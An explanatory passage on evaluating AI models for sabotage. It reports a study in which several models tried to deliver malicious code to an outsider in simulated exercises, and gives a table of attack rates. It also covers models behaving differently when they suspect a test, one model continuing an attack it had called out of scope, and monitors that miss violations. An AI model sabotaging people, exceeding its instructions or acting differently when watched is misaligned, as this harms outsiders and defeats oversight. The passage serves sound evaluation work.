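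*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
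| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

If Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 1% on its attack rate, at 95% confidence. But they came from 100 scenarios with three runs each, and runs of the same scenario may be correlated, so 3% is a safer bound for new scenarios of the same kind.

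Even that bound may not apply outside a test. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits they have been given. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Models with this suspicion generally did not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment rather than recognition of the test. UK AISI gave a similar warning about Opus 4.7, an earlier model that never actively continued sabotage in UK AISI's tests.

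GPT-5.5's clean result has a different weakness. Its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack where the attack is easier.

A model can also look worse because it detects a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it believed nobody could be harmed, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

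The form of the test matters too. In replays of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, including that the maintainer was a real person. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so a test that only asked questions would have missed the failure. The starting point may also matter. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the incident.

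Checking outputs during actual use avoids the difference between test inputs and real ones. If a million uses produce no violation and the pattern of use stays the same, the 3/n bound is 3 in a million. But this assumes that the monitor recognises every violation. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

A monitor that catches one violation in ten therefore raises the bound to 3 in 100,000. Estimating $s$ is hard when a model's reasoning makes a harmful action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a related incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason, according to the company's own analysis.
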